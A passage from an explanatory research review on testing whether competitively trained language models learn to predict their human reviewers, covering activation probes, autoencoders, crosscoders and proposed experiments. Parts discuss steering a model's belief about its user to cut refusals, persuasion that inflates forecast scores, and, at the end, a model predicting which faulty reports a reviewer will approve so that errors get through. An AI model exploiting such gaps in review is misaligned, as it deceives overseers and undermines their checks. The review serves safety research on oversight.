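Both models had already been through chat training, so the study doesn't show what their base models represented. Zhu and colleagues leave the question of how these representations develop during training to future work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 follow-up that found belief representations are more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning. The follow-up also found that irrelevant changes to the prompt shift a model's representation of what a character believes, while its representation of the facts is fairly stable. Since instruction tuning alone can improve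 these representations, the developer should also probe the checkpoint from just before the games.

### What a model believes about its user

A reviewer is more like a user than a character in a story, because the model usually has to infer what a user is like from what the user writes. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied what three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters infer about their users. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about things such as the user's education, trust in AI and intentions. They used the model's answers as labels, whether or not the answers were true.

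Both kinds of label are useful for studying how a model represents a reviewer. A probe fitted to the reviewer's actual beliefs, which the developer can learn by asking, tests whether the activations contain those beliefs, while a probe fitted to the model's answers tests what the model would say about the reviewer. The most interesting result for elicitation would be a base model whose activations predict the reviewer's beliefs better than its answers do.

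They also found that probes fitted to prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 (out of 1) on similar prompts, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes fitted to natural conversations scored about 0.70 on such conversations. The scenes about the noon correction state outright what the reviewer has read, so a probe fitted to them could fail on real review threads in the same way. The developer should fit probes to real threads too.

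Holmov and colleagues then tried to change the models' beliefs about the user. They trained a small module to compress one model's activations, after it had read a conversation, into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, received those numbers and had to give the same answers about the user. Shifting the 128 numbers along one direction changed 78 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the intended ones, compared with 21 per cent for shifting the original activations and 13 per cent for a random shift. Probes could read the user's attributes almost equally well from the compressed numbers and the original activations, so a place where a belief is easy to read may not be a good place to change it. Shifting the compressed numbers also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes.

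In one of these changes, the researchers shifted Llama's view of the user from hostile to well-meaning, and its refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests fell from 98 to 62 per cent. Similarly, a model's belief about its reviewer could change what it submits, even if the model never states that belief in writing.

### Moving a probe from one model to the next

Applying a base model's probe to the bargainer makes sense only if training leaves the activations in roughly the same format. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes for harmful requests. Tsatsos fitted a probe to each of four base models and applied it to two successors, one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning and the other the developer's chat model.

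AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random safe one. Moving the probe changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set, although the direction separating harmful from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probe's score reflects only the part of a change that lies along the probe's direction w, and a rotation of 35 degrees still leaves cos 35° = 0.82 of the separation along the old direction.

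Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely moved. Their cosine similarity with the base model's was at least 0.9998, an angle of about one degree or less. If bargaining changed the activations that little, a probe trained on the base model would almost certainly still work on the bargainer, so the probe's success would be weak evidence for elicitation. A small change could still matter, since the part of the activations that encodes a reviewer's belief may also be small. Fine-tuning on example negotiations, which Bergemann and colleagues did before reinforcement learning, would probably move the activations more than the games would.

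### Following features through training

A probe can find only the properties its labels mark. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained without labels, to look for changes they didn't anticipate. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and approximates each set of activations by adding up a few of them at different strengths. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to have a recognizable meaning, such as the start of a new paragraph.

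If researchers trained a new autoencoder for every checkpoint, feature 500 in one would not correspond to feature 500 in the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore trained one autoencoder on activations pooled from a model and its later checkpoints, then froze it. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics problems in a required format. The autoencoder represented each set of 1,536 activations as a combination of 32 features out of 12,288. The researchers compared each feature's average strength at 13 points between the start and step 600.

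Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the last layers. About 86 per cent of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas, while those that weakened were active on the people, objects and units in the problems.

To check whether these features mattered, the researchers added the strengthened ones to the starting model's activations without training it. The table gives percentages on a set of mathematics problems.

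| Model | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

This short RL run mostly got the model to put its answer where the grader looked for it. In one example, the starting model worked out the right answer, 7, but lost the mark because it didn't wrap it in the required tag. According to the abstract, adding the features recovers around 80 per cent of RL's gain. In this table it recovers slightly more than the whole gain, but the test was small, and the 95 per cent interval around 19.2 runs from 13 to 27.

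A separate test used 29 school problems that a related mathematics model got wrong before RL, when always choosing its most probable next token, and right afterwards. When the pre-RL model was sampled 64 times per problem, the pass@k method, at least one answer was correct for all 29. On average, 23.5 per cent of samples were correct, so these successes were not rare. With only 29 problems, this result is still compatible with about one in ten of RL's new solutions being out of the earlier model's reach.

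Removing the features for arithmetic reasoning from the RL-trained model lowered its accuracy on school problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Adding the arithmetic features to the model from before RL recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points gained in training. The RL-trained model kept these features active throughout its answer, while in the earlier model they faded, which may be why adding them at a constant strength couldn't replace the training.

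The small recovery looks like what acquisition predicts, but the same paper's sampling test and another of its checks suggest that RL mostly brought out existing ability. With worked examples in its prompt, the model without RL solved 74.8 per cent of the school problems, compared with 76.0 per cent for the RL-trained model without examples. On harder problems, examples closed only about a third of the gap, bringing the model without RL to 45.2 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent for the RL-trained model. So if the developer pushes the bargainer's base model and its forecasts don't improve, that alone is weak evidence that the games taught the bargainer something new.

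This study has several limitations. Its main starting model was instruction-tuned, not a base model. The autoencoder left about 52 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the measurements of change come from the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer, so both could have missed a new ability. The abstract mentions a synthetic test of whether RL can create new features, but the paper reports no results from it. The model's mathematics did improve when Du and colleagues trained it for another 2,000 steps, with the share of correct answers in any format rising from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

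### Features that only one model has

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature's score is the size of its direction in the trained model divided by the sum of its sizes in both models. For example, a feature with size 3 in the trained model and size 1 in the base model scores 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A score of 0.5 means that both models have the feature equally, and a score near 1 means that only the trained model has it.

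Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare supervised fine-tuning and RL on the same base model and mathematics data. After both, most features scored close to 0.5, meaning that the base and trained models shared them about equally. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced many features that scored near 1, meaning that they were mostly new to the trained model, while RL produced very few. If a bargainer learned from example negotiations before it played, a new feature is therefore more likely to have come from the examples than from the games.

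They also built a crosscoder that covers three models at once. A developer could use this method on the base model, a control copy trained by RL on single-player tasks, and the bargainer. A feature found mainly in the bargainer might be something that competition taught, while one found in both trained models would suggest an effect of RL in general.

Shi and colleagues collected the questions from five non-mathematical tests that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. A small set of features, 50 in one pair of models and 16 in the other, was more active in the RL model on these questions across all five tests. Strengthening these features in the base models corrected between 12.5 and 55.6 per cent of the wrong answers. They conclude that the base models already had the knowledge.

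That conclusion needs a stronger test. The base models had failed all of these questions, so their scores could only rise. On a question with four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time, and half of the ten reported gains are no larger than that. The main results also lack a control that strengthens the same number of randomly chosen features. A similar experiment on the bargainer should include that control, along with decisions that the base model forecast well, because strengthening features may spoil good forecasts while it improves bad ones.

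Some variations handle harder comparisons. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations, so all its features describe what changed. That seems useful for RL, which changes the model so little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, which is closer to training on one kind of game. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with no common ancestor, using 100 million pairs of activations from the same text. The filtering experiment would need something similar, because a model pretrained without text about people has its own internal format, and there would be no reason to expect another model's probe to work on it.

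### When a probe misleads

A probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. With 4,096 activations and 400 scenes, logistic regression can usually fit any labels, so accuracy on the fitted scenes is not evidence that the model represents the answer. Accuracy on other scenes is also suspect if they describe the same reports. A control for this is to give each report a random label, shared by all its scenes, and fit the probe again. If the probe still scores well above 50 per cent on the other scenes, it must be recognizing the reports. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses similar controls and finds that its probes fit the real targets better than shuffled or random ones. However, the "beliefs" it studies are probabilities over the states of a random process and do not involve people.

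In the four-way design, a linear probe also can't succeed by combining separate facts itself. Suppose the model stores only two separate facts, whether the reviewer has read the correction (s, 0 or 1) and whether the statement gives the new total (t, 0 or 1). A linear probe on these computes w₁s + w₂t + b. The statement is true for the reviewer when s and t are equal, and the probe's scores for those two cases add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The scores for the two false cases have the same sum, so the probe can't make the first pair positive and the second pair negative. If a linear probe succeeds, the model itself must have combined the two facts, whereas a more complex probe could combine them on its own.

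The answer may also be visible in the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reexamined a task meant to show that models can monitor conflicts between their own beliefs. Probes given only the model's initial numerical codes for the names, without any context, matched or beat the models themselves. This also undermined an intervention experiment, because the intervention could have disturbed only a calculation based on those names. In the study of harmful requests, Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the words. The probes were better by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on prompts written so that alarming words appeared in both safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", but by as little as 0.03 on other prompts. The developer should run the same word-only check on the review threads.

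A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test for this, the developer can push the bargainer's activations along the probe's direction, or remove that direction, and measure the change in the bargainer's Brier score. A random push of the same size shows how much harm any disturbance does. Stronger pushes should have larger effects, up to a point. *Don't Ask* (2026) checked its probes this way, using a separate model to judge which of two responses was closer to the intended state. The judge's accuracy rose with the strength of the push in 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

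The direction of the push should depend on the facts of each case, towards "the reviewer will object" for some reports and away from it for others. If the developer pushes every forecast towards rejection, the score may improve only because the model had been too optimistic.

Finally, a probe can fail because training changed how the model represents the information. The control is to fit a new probe to each model and compare it with the probe carried over from before training. These invented percentages show how accurately each probe classifies scenes about new reports, where guessing scores 50.

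| Probe | Tested on the base model | Tested on the bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the base model | 78 | 62 |
| Fitted to the bargainer | 61 | 80 |
| Fitted to each model with shuffled labels | 51 | 50 |

A probe fitted to the base model reaches 78 per cent, so the information about the reviewer's beliefs was already there before the games, in a different format. A developer who fitted a probe only to the bargainer would see 80 and 61 per cent and might wrongly conclude that the games had taught the model to track those beliefs.

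If a new probe fitted to the base model also fails, the information may still be there in a form a linear probe can't read. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which linear probes made many errors when reading the state of a 64-square board from a model's activations, while more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Later researchers found a linear encoding. A developer who wants to claim acquisition should therefore try other layers, other labels and more complex probes on the base model. The shuffled-label control is most important for the more complex probes, because they could learn the task by themselves.

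## Testing predictions on people the model has not met

A developer can filter the pretraining text, change the opponents and probe a model's activations without human reviewers. But to test the claim that a model predicts its overseers better, the developer has to compare its forecasts with what people decide. Those people should be new to the model, because otherwise it may do well by remembering them from training.

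Some measures that are easier to collect can improve while the model's forecasts of real reviewers stay as poor as before. These include the number of games it wins and how well it predicts the next reply in recorded conversations or the verdicts of a language model playing the reviewer.

### Winning more without predicting better

In the hide-and-seek experiments, payoffs rose while forecasts stayed poor. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found something similar in the inspection game, which psychologists use with people. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Language models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that played the employer and anticipated how the employee would react to its choices. In one condition the researchers asked the model only for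 a choice, and in the other they asked it to predict the employer's choice first.

| Model | Average payoff, choice only | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than guessing |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About the same as guessing |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than guessing |

Asking for a prediction raised all three models' payoffs, although only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek may have gained by becoming harder to anticipate. It worked in 1.4 per cent of rounds and almost never changed its choice when asked only to choose, but it changed its choice in 39 per cent of rounds when asked to predict first.

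### Recorded conversations and simulated partners

Recorded conversations involve real people, but nobody controlled what was said to them. Jiang and Wang point out that negotiators may concede when they already expect agreement. A model trained on such records can learn that agreement follows concessions without learning whether conceding makes agreement more likely.

The same problem can affect a record of reviews. Suppose half of all reports are good, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of good reports and 30 per cent of poor ones, whether or not they open with a summary. Careful writers like summaries, so 80 per cent of the good reports have one, compared with 20 per cent of the poor ones. The reviewer would then approve 78 per cent of reports with a summary and 42 per cent of those without. A model could learn to forecast approval from the summary alone. If the developer then added a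 summary to every report, the approval rate would still be 60 per cent.

Statisticians write the chance of response Y in the records as P(Y | h, a), where h is the history so far and a is the move somebody happened to make. If an experimenter sets the move instead, they write it as P(Y | h, do(a)). A model choosing what to submit needs the second quantity, which can be estimated from the records only under extra assumptions, for example that the records include everything that affected both the move and the response.

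A simulated reviewer avoids this problem because the developer can send it anything, but it may not behave like a person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, measured how much simulated partners can differ from people. They trained agents by self-play on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver onion soup together. They then recorded the agents playing with people and calculated how much probability each agent's own strategy assigned to the person's moves.

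The self-play agents predicted human players poorly. Agents trained in a small population of other agents also did poorly, which suggests that a little variety among artificial partners isn't enough. A simple program trained to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games for each kitchen, did much better. The agents trained without people so often gave high probability to the wrong move that the researchers set a minimum probability of 0.001 for every move to keep the scores manageable, which helped those agents the most.

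In a study with 60 people, the researchers also tested an agent trained by RL with the imitation program as its partner. It earned more with people than the self-play agents did in three of the five kitchens and about as much in the other two. All these agents were small neural networks that had not been trained on any text about people, so a language model trained by self-play might do better.

### An audit of 113 works

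Jiang and Wang looked for studies that avoid all of these problems. They call an experiment a direct forecast evaluation if the system or the experimenter chooses the action, a real person responds to it, and a model's forecast of that response, based on the action, is compared with what the person did. The model may be tested on old data, as long as it did not learn from the responses it is forecasting.

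They classified 113 works published between 1999 and 2026, most of them about systems that model other agents. Seven had no evaluation that they could classify. This is what the main evaluation measured in the other 106.

| Main evaluation | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
| Whether the system achieved its goal | 40 |
| What follows the actions in recorded data | 32 |
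| How a person responded to an action the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

Only 2 of the 9 also scored a proper forecast of the person's response, and neither used a language model. Travis Mandel and colleagues chose tutoring steps at random in an educational game and predicted what learners would do next. Harold Soh and colleagues showed people a robot that succeeded or failed at a task, also at random, and predicted how much those people would trust it with other tasks.

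Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 language-model works, and none qualified. Three involved people who talked to a system or played a role, but the researchers did not score a forecast of what those people would do next.

The audit can't show how common such tests are across the field. Jiang and Wang found both qualifying studies only in a later search for such cases, so they may have missed others. Language models proposed the first classifications, and an author who knew the hypothesis then checked them. A second author classified the crucial cases without seeing those decisions and identified the same two studies.

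### Changing minds without predicting them

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems persuade people, but did not test the systems' forecasts. AI systems and human persuaders argued for policies in text conversations. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The AI systems moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders, and beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points.

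Most of this advantage seems to have come from the amount of information. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far they moved opinions.

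A persuader can make many claims to everyone without knowing which will work on whom, so the AI's success shows little about whether it could have predicted how a particular person would respond. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. These averages measure influence on a group. To test the AI's predictions, the researchers would have to record how much it expected each person to give and compare that with what the person gave.

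Persuasion can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose a reviewer approves 60 per cent of a model's reports, and the model forecasts 0.6 every time. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The model then learns to attach a long, persuasive note to every report, and approvals rise to 90 per cent. If it now forecasts 0.9 every time, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The score has improved by 0.15, but the model still can't tell which reports the reviewer will reject.

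### A negotiation with two possible messages

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment, not yet run, that would separate the forecast from the influence. A system negotiates with one person. At a turn chosen by a rule fixed in advance, a coin flip determines whether the system sends a prepared message that concedes an item or one that repeats the offer with a justification. The researchers record whether the person accepts on the next turn.

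Before the coin toss, the researchers record three predictors' estimates of the chance that the person will accept. The first predictor uses the conversation so far and the message, the second uses only the conversation, and the third, an action-only baseline, uses only each message's average acceptance rate. The researchers fit all three on other people's negotiations and then freeze them.

The full predictor passes only if it has a better Brier score than both of the others. Beating the conversation-only predictor shows that it uses the message. Beating the average acceptance rates shows that it uses the conversation, rather than relying only on the fact that people accept concessions more often than justifications. For each comparison, the researchers would resample the participants many times, recalculate the average difference in error, and require the middle 95 per cent of the results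 to lie entirely above zero.

Passing this test would not show that the system negotiates well. In the educational game, the model that predicted learners better led to a tutoring policy that earned less reward.

### The same test for reviewers

To adapt this to the invented bargainer, the developer would replace the two messages with two honest versions of one piece of work, such as a report with a cost estimate and the same report without it. The developer would flip a coin to choose which version each reviewer sees. Reviewers would agree in advance to take part, knowing that a model wrote the reports, that they might get either version, and that researchers were recording forecasts of their decisions. They should not see the forecasts until the end, because a reviewer who sees a forecast of rejection may look harder for reasons to reject.

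The test would compare forecasts from four sources: the base model asked a plain question, the base model after thorough elicitation, a copy trained by RL without an opponent, and the competitively trained bargainer. The two trained models would get the same elicitation effort as the base model. Every prompt would include ten of the reviewer's earlier decisions, and none of the reviewers' decisions would appear in any model's training data.

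All four models should forecast reviewers' decisions on the same reports, which could include an equal number from each trained model. If each model forecast decisions only on its own reports, the one that wrote the best reports would have the easiest task, because reviewers would approve nearly all of them.

For each report, a model gives the chance of approval with the cost estimate, the chance without it, and the chance when it isn't told which version the reviewer will get. A fair coin picks the version, so a consistent model's third answer is the average of the first two. If it answers 0.8 and 0.4, its third answer should be 0.6. The developer stores all the answers before tossing the coin, then compares each model with other reviewers' average approval rate for each version.

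People may not behave as usual when they know they are working with an AI. Carroll and colleagues told participants they were playing with one, and many stopped trying to play well and got in the agent's way to see what it would do. The researchers removed 41 recordings, mostly for that reason. When they included those recordings, the advantage of the agent trained on human play over the self-play agent was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The developer should therefore decide before the experiment which reviews to exclude.

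Human players also learned the agents' habits during a game and worked around them. A reviewer who sees many reports from the same model will probably do the same, so a forecast based on the first ten decisions may be out of date by the fortieth. Asking each reviewer for only a few decisions reduces this problem, but the developer then needs more reviewers.

### How many decisions it would take

The most important comparison is between the competitively trained model and the copy trained without an opponent. Suppose the copy's squared error is 0.02 larger on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across decisions. With n decisions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√n.

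To have an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of that, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 makes the result clear the threshold four times in five. So

n = (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 21² = 441

The number of decisions needed grows quickly if the difference is smaller or the data are noisier. Finding a difference of 0.01 would take 1,764 decisions. Finding a difference of 0.02 would take 784 if the standard deviation were 0.2, as in the earlier examples.

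The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent, but one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer makes ten decisions and the differences for one reviewer have a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many decisions, or about 640 from 64 reviewers. The test is also harder to pass if the model has to beat two baselines. If each comparison has an 80 per cent chance of success and the two are independent, the chance of passing both is 64 per cent.

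Jiang and Wang suggest calculating each missing review twice, once as an approval and once as a rejection, to find the best and worst possible results. Suppose 21 of the 441 reviews never arrive, and for each of these the control model had forecast 0.5 and the bargainer 0.8. An approval would count 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 in the bargainer's favour, and a rejection would count 0.25 − 0.64 = −0.39. If the 420 reviews that did arrive average 0.02, the full average could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.029. Losing one review in twenty could hide almost the whole gain, so paying people to finish may be better value than recruiting more.

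### Gains on people and gains on AI

If competition taught the bargainer mainly about language models, it should get better at predicting a language model than at predicting people. The developer can test this by giving the same reports to an AI reviewer from a model family that the bargainer never played against, and having all four models forecast that reviewer's verdicts too. These Brier scores are invented and assume that people and the AI reviewer each approve half of the reports, so a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

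| Model | Human reviewers | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain question | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Base model after elicitation | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Trained without an opponent | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trained by competition | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Competitive training improved the model's forecasts of people by 0.02 and its forecasts of the AI reviewer by 0.08. With 441 independent cases of each kind and a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between these gains would be about 0.04 to 0.08. A developer who tested only with the AI reviewer would have overestimated the gain on people by a factor of four.

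Equal gains would suggest acquisition, and a gain on people alone would suggest elicitation. The gain on the AI reviewer could also be larger simply because the AI is more consistent than people. If it always gives the same verdict on the same report, a good forecaster can score close to zero, while a person's decisions may also depend on mood and time of day. The developer can check the AI reviewer's consistency by sending it each report several times, but this is harder with people because they will remember the report.

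In Decrypto, a board game about secret codes, two players can do well just by sharing the same associations. Two teammates, Alice and Bob, know the same four secret words. Each turn, Alice gets a three-digit code that points to three of the words, and she gives a hint for each, such as "Zeus" for "thunder". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, try to guess the code. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, built simple players that choose hints from lists of related words. When Alice and Bob used the same list, they understood each other very well, even when Alice chose obscure hints. When they used different lists and Alice chose from more than 128 hints for each word, most games ended in misunderstanding.

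One of their tests is similar to predicting how a reviewer will respond. After Alice gives her hints, the researchers ask her to predict Eve's guess. Alice knows the secret words and Eve doesn't, much as a model knows about flaws in its report that the reviewer may not notice. A model that expects Eve to guess correctly every time has not allowed for that difference. Lupu and colleagues report that the leading reasoning models of 2025 did significantly worse on their tests of this kind than older models.

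In ten games, human teams played Alice and Bob against a Llama model as Eve. Testing forecasts of people would instead require a model to play Alice and a person to play Eve. The developer could then compare how well each of the four models predicts a human Eve and an Eve that is a copy of itself. If competitive training improves only the predictions of the copy, it has taught the model to predict itself.

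### People who don't play the best move

A model can also do well in games by assuming that everybody plays perfectly. Carroll and colleagues explain why competition seldom corrects this assumption. In their competitive example, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent expects a perfect opponent to hold it to 3 points. The opponent makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In their cooperative example, the agent expects its partner to help it to 8 points, but the partner chooses badly and the agent gets 1. Bargaining is partly competitive and partly cooperative, because a buyer who walks away from a fair price also costs the seller its profit. But in self-play the bargainer never meets a human buyer who does this.

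To separate a model of people from a model of perfect players, the developer needs situations in which the two predict different things. Rock-paper-scissors is a well-studied game that provides them. A perfect player chooses each move at random, a third of the time. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, review evidence that people favour rock on the first move. People also tend towards win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that one of the hide-and-seek programs followed.

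Some of these departures are too small to be useful. Suppose 40 per cent of people open with rock. A forecast of 0.40 would beat a forecast of one third by only 0.0044 on average on the Brier score, and detecting that difference with 80 per cent power would take about 1,700 people. The developer should look for situations where people and perfect players differ much more.

Wang and colleagues compared four language models with 411 people in games against 15 programs whose patterns a careful player could exploit. The human records contained 129,087 choices. The strongest models won more often than people did. The researchers also searched for short programs that reproduced each player's choices, and the best one for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate model of its opponent than the best one for people. The study comes from Google, which makes Gemini, though the human records come from other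 researchers.

Sohail and colleagues found a similar gap. They had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths. People adapted well to the simplest program but not to the one that reasoned most deeply, while GPT-5 adapted to all of them and scored higher against the more sophisticated ones. The test conditions favoured GPT-5, which could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose and no written history.

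A model as good at these games as GPT-5 might predict that people will find the best reply because it would find it itself. Suppose a program is about to play rock, so the best reply is paper, and 45 per cent of people choose paper. A model that forecasts 0.85 has an expected Brier score of 0.41, against 0.25 for a forecast of 0.45. The developer could detect that difference with about 49 people. The records already exist, so this would be an easy first test of the four models, provided the records were not in their pretraining text.

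People also depart from the best strategy because they want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with tomatoes, in which tomato soup takes many extra moves. A player who dislikes onions may cook only tomatoes anyway. An agent trained only with partners that cook onion soup then spoils the player's plan.

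Reviewers also have preferences, and they miss things. An ideal reviewer would approve every correct report and reject every faulty one. This table compares that ideal with an invented reviewer who always wants a cost estimate and rarely checks references.

| Report | Ideal reviewer | This reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a cost estimate | Approves | Approves |
| Correct, without a cost estimate | Approves | Rejects |
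| Cites an invented source, with a cost estimate | Rejects | Approves |
| Cites an invented source, without a cost estimate | Rejects | Rejects |

A model that has learned only what a good report looks like would be right about the reports in the top and bottom rows and wrong about those in the other two. If most of the test reports were like those in the top and bottom rows, the model would seem to understand this reviewer. The developer should therefore include plenty of reports on which the reviewer's judgment differs from the ideal, and score them separately.

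For safety, the most important cases are the faulty reports that a given reviewer approves, because a model that can predict these approvals could identify which errors will get through. Testing this ability requires showing reviewers reports with planted errors. The reviewers should agree to this in advance without knowing which reports are affected, and the developer should make sure that nobody uses those reports afterwards. Knowing about the planted errors will probably make some reviewers check references more carefully than usual, so the experiment may underestimate how often they approve faulty work in practice.
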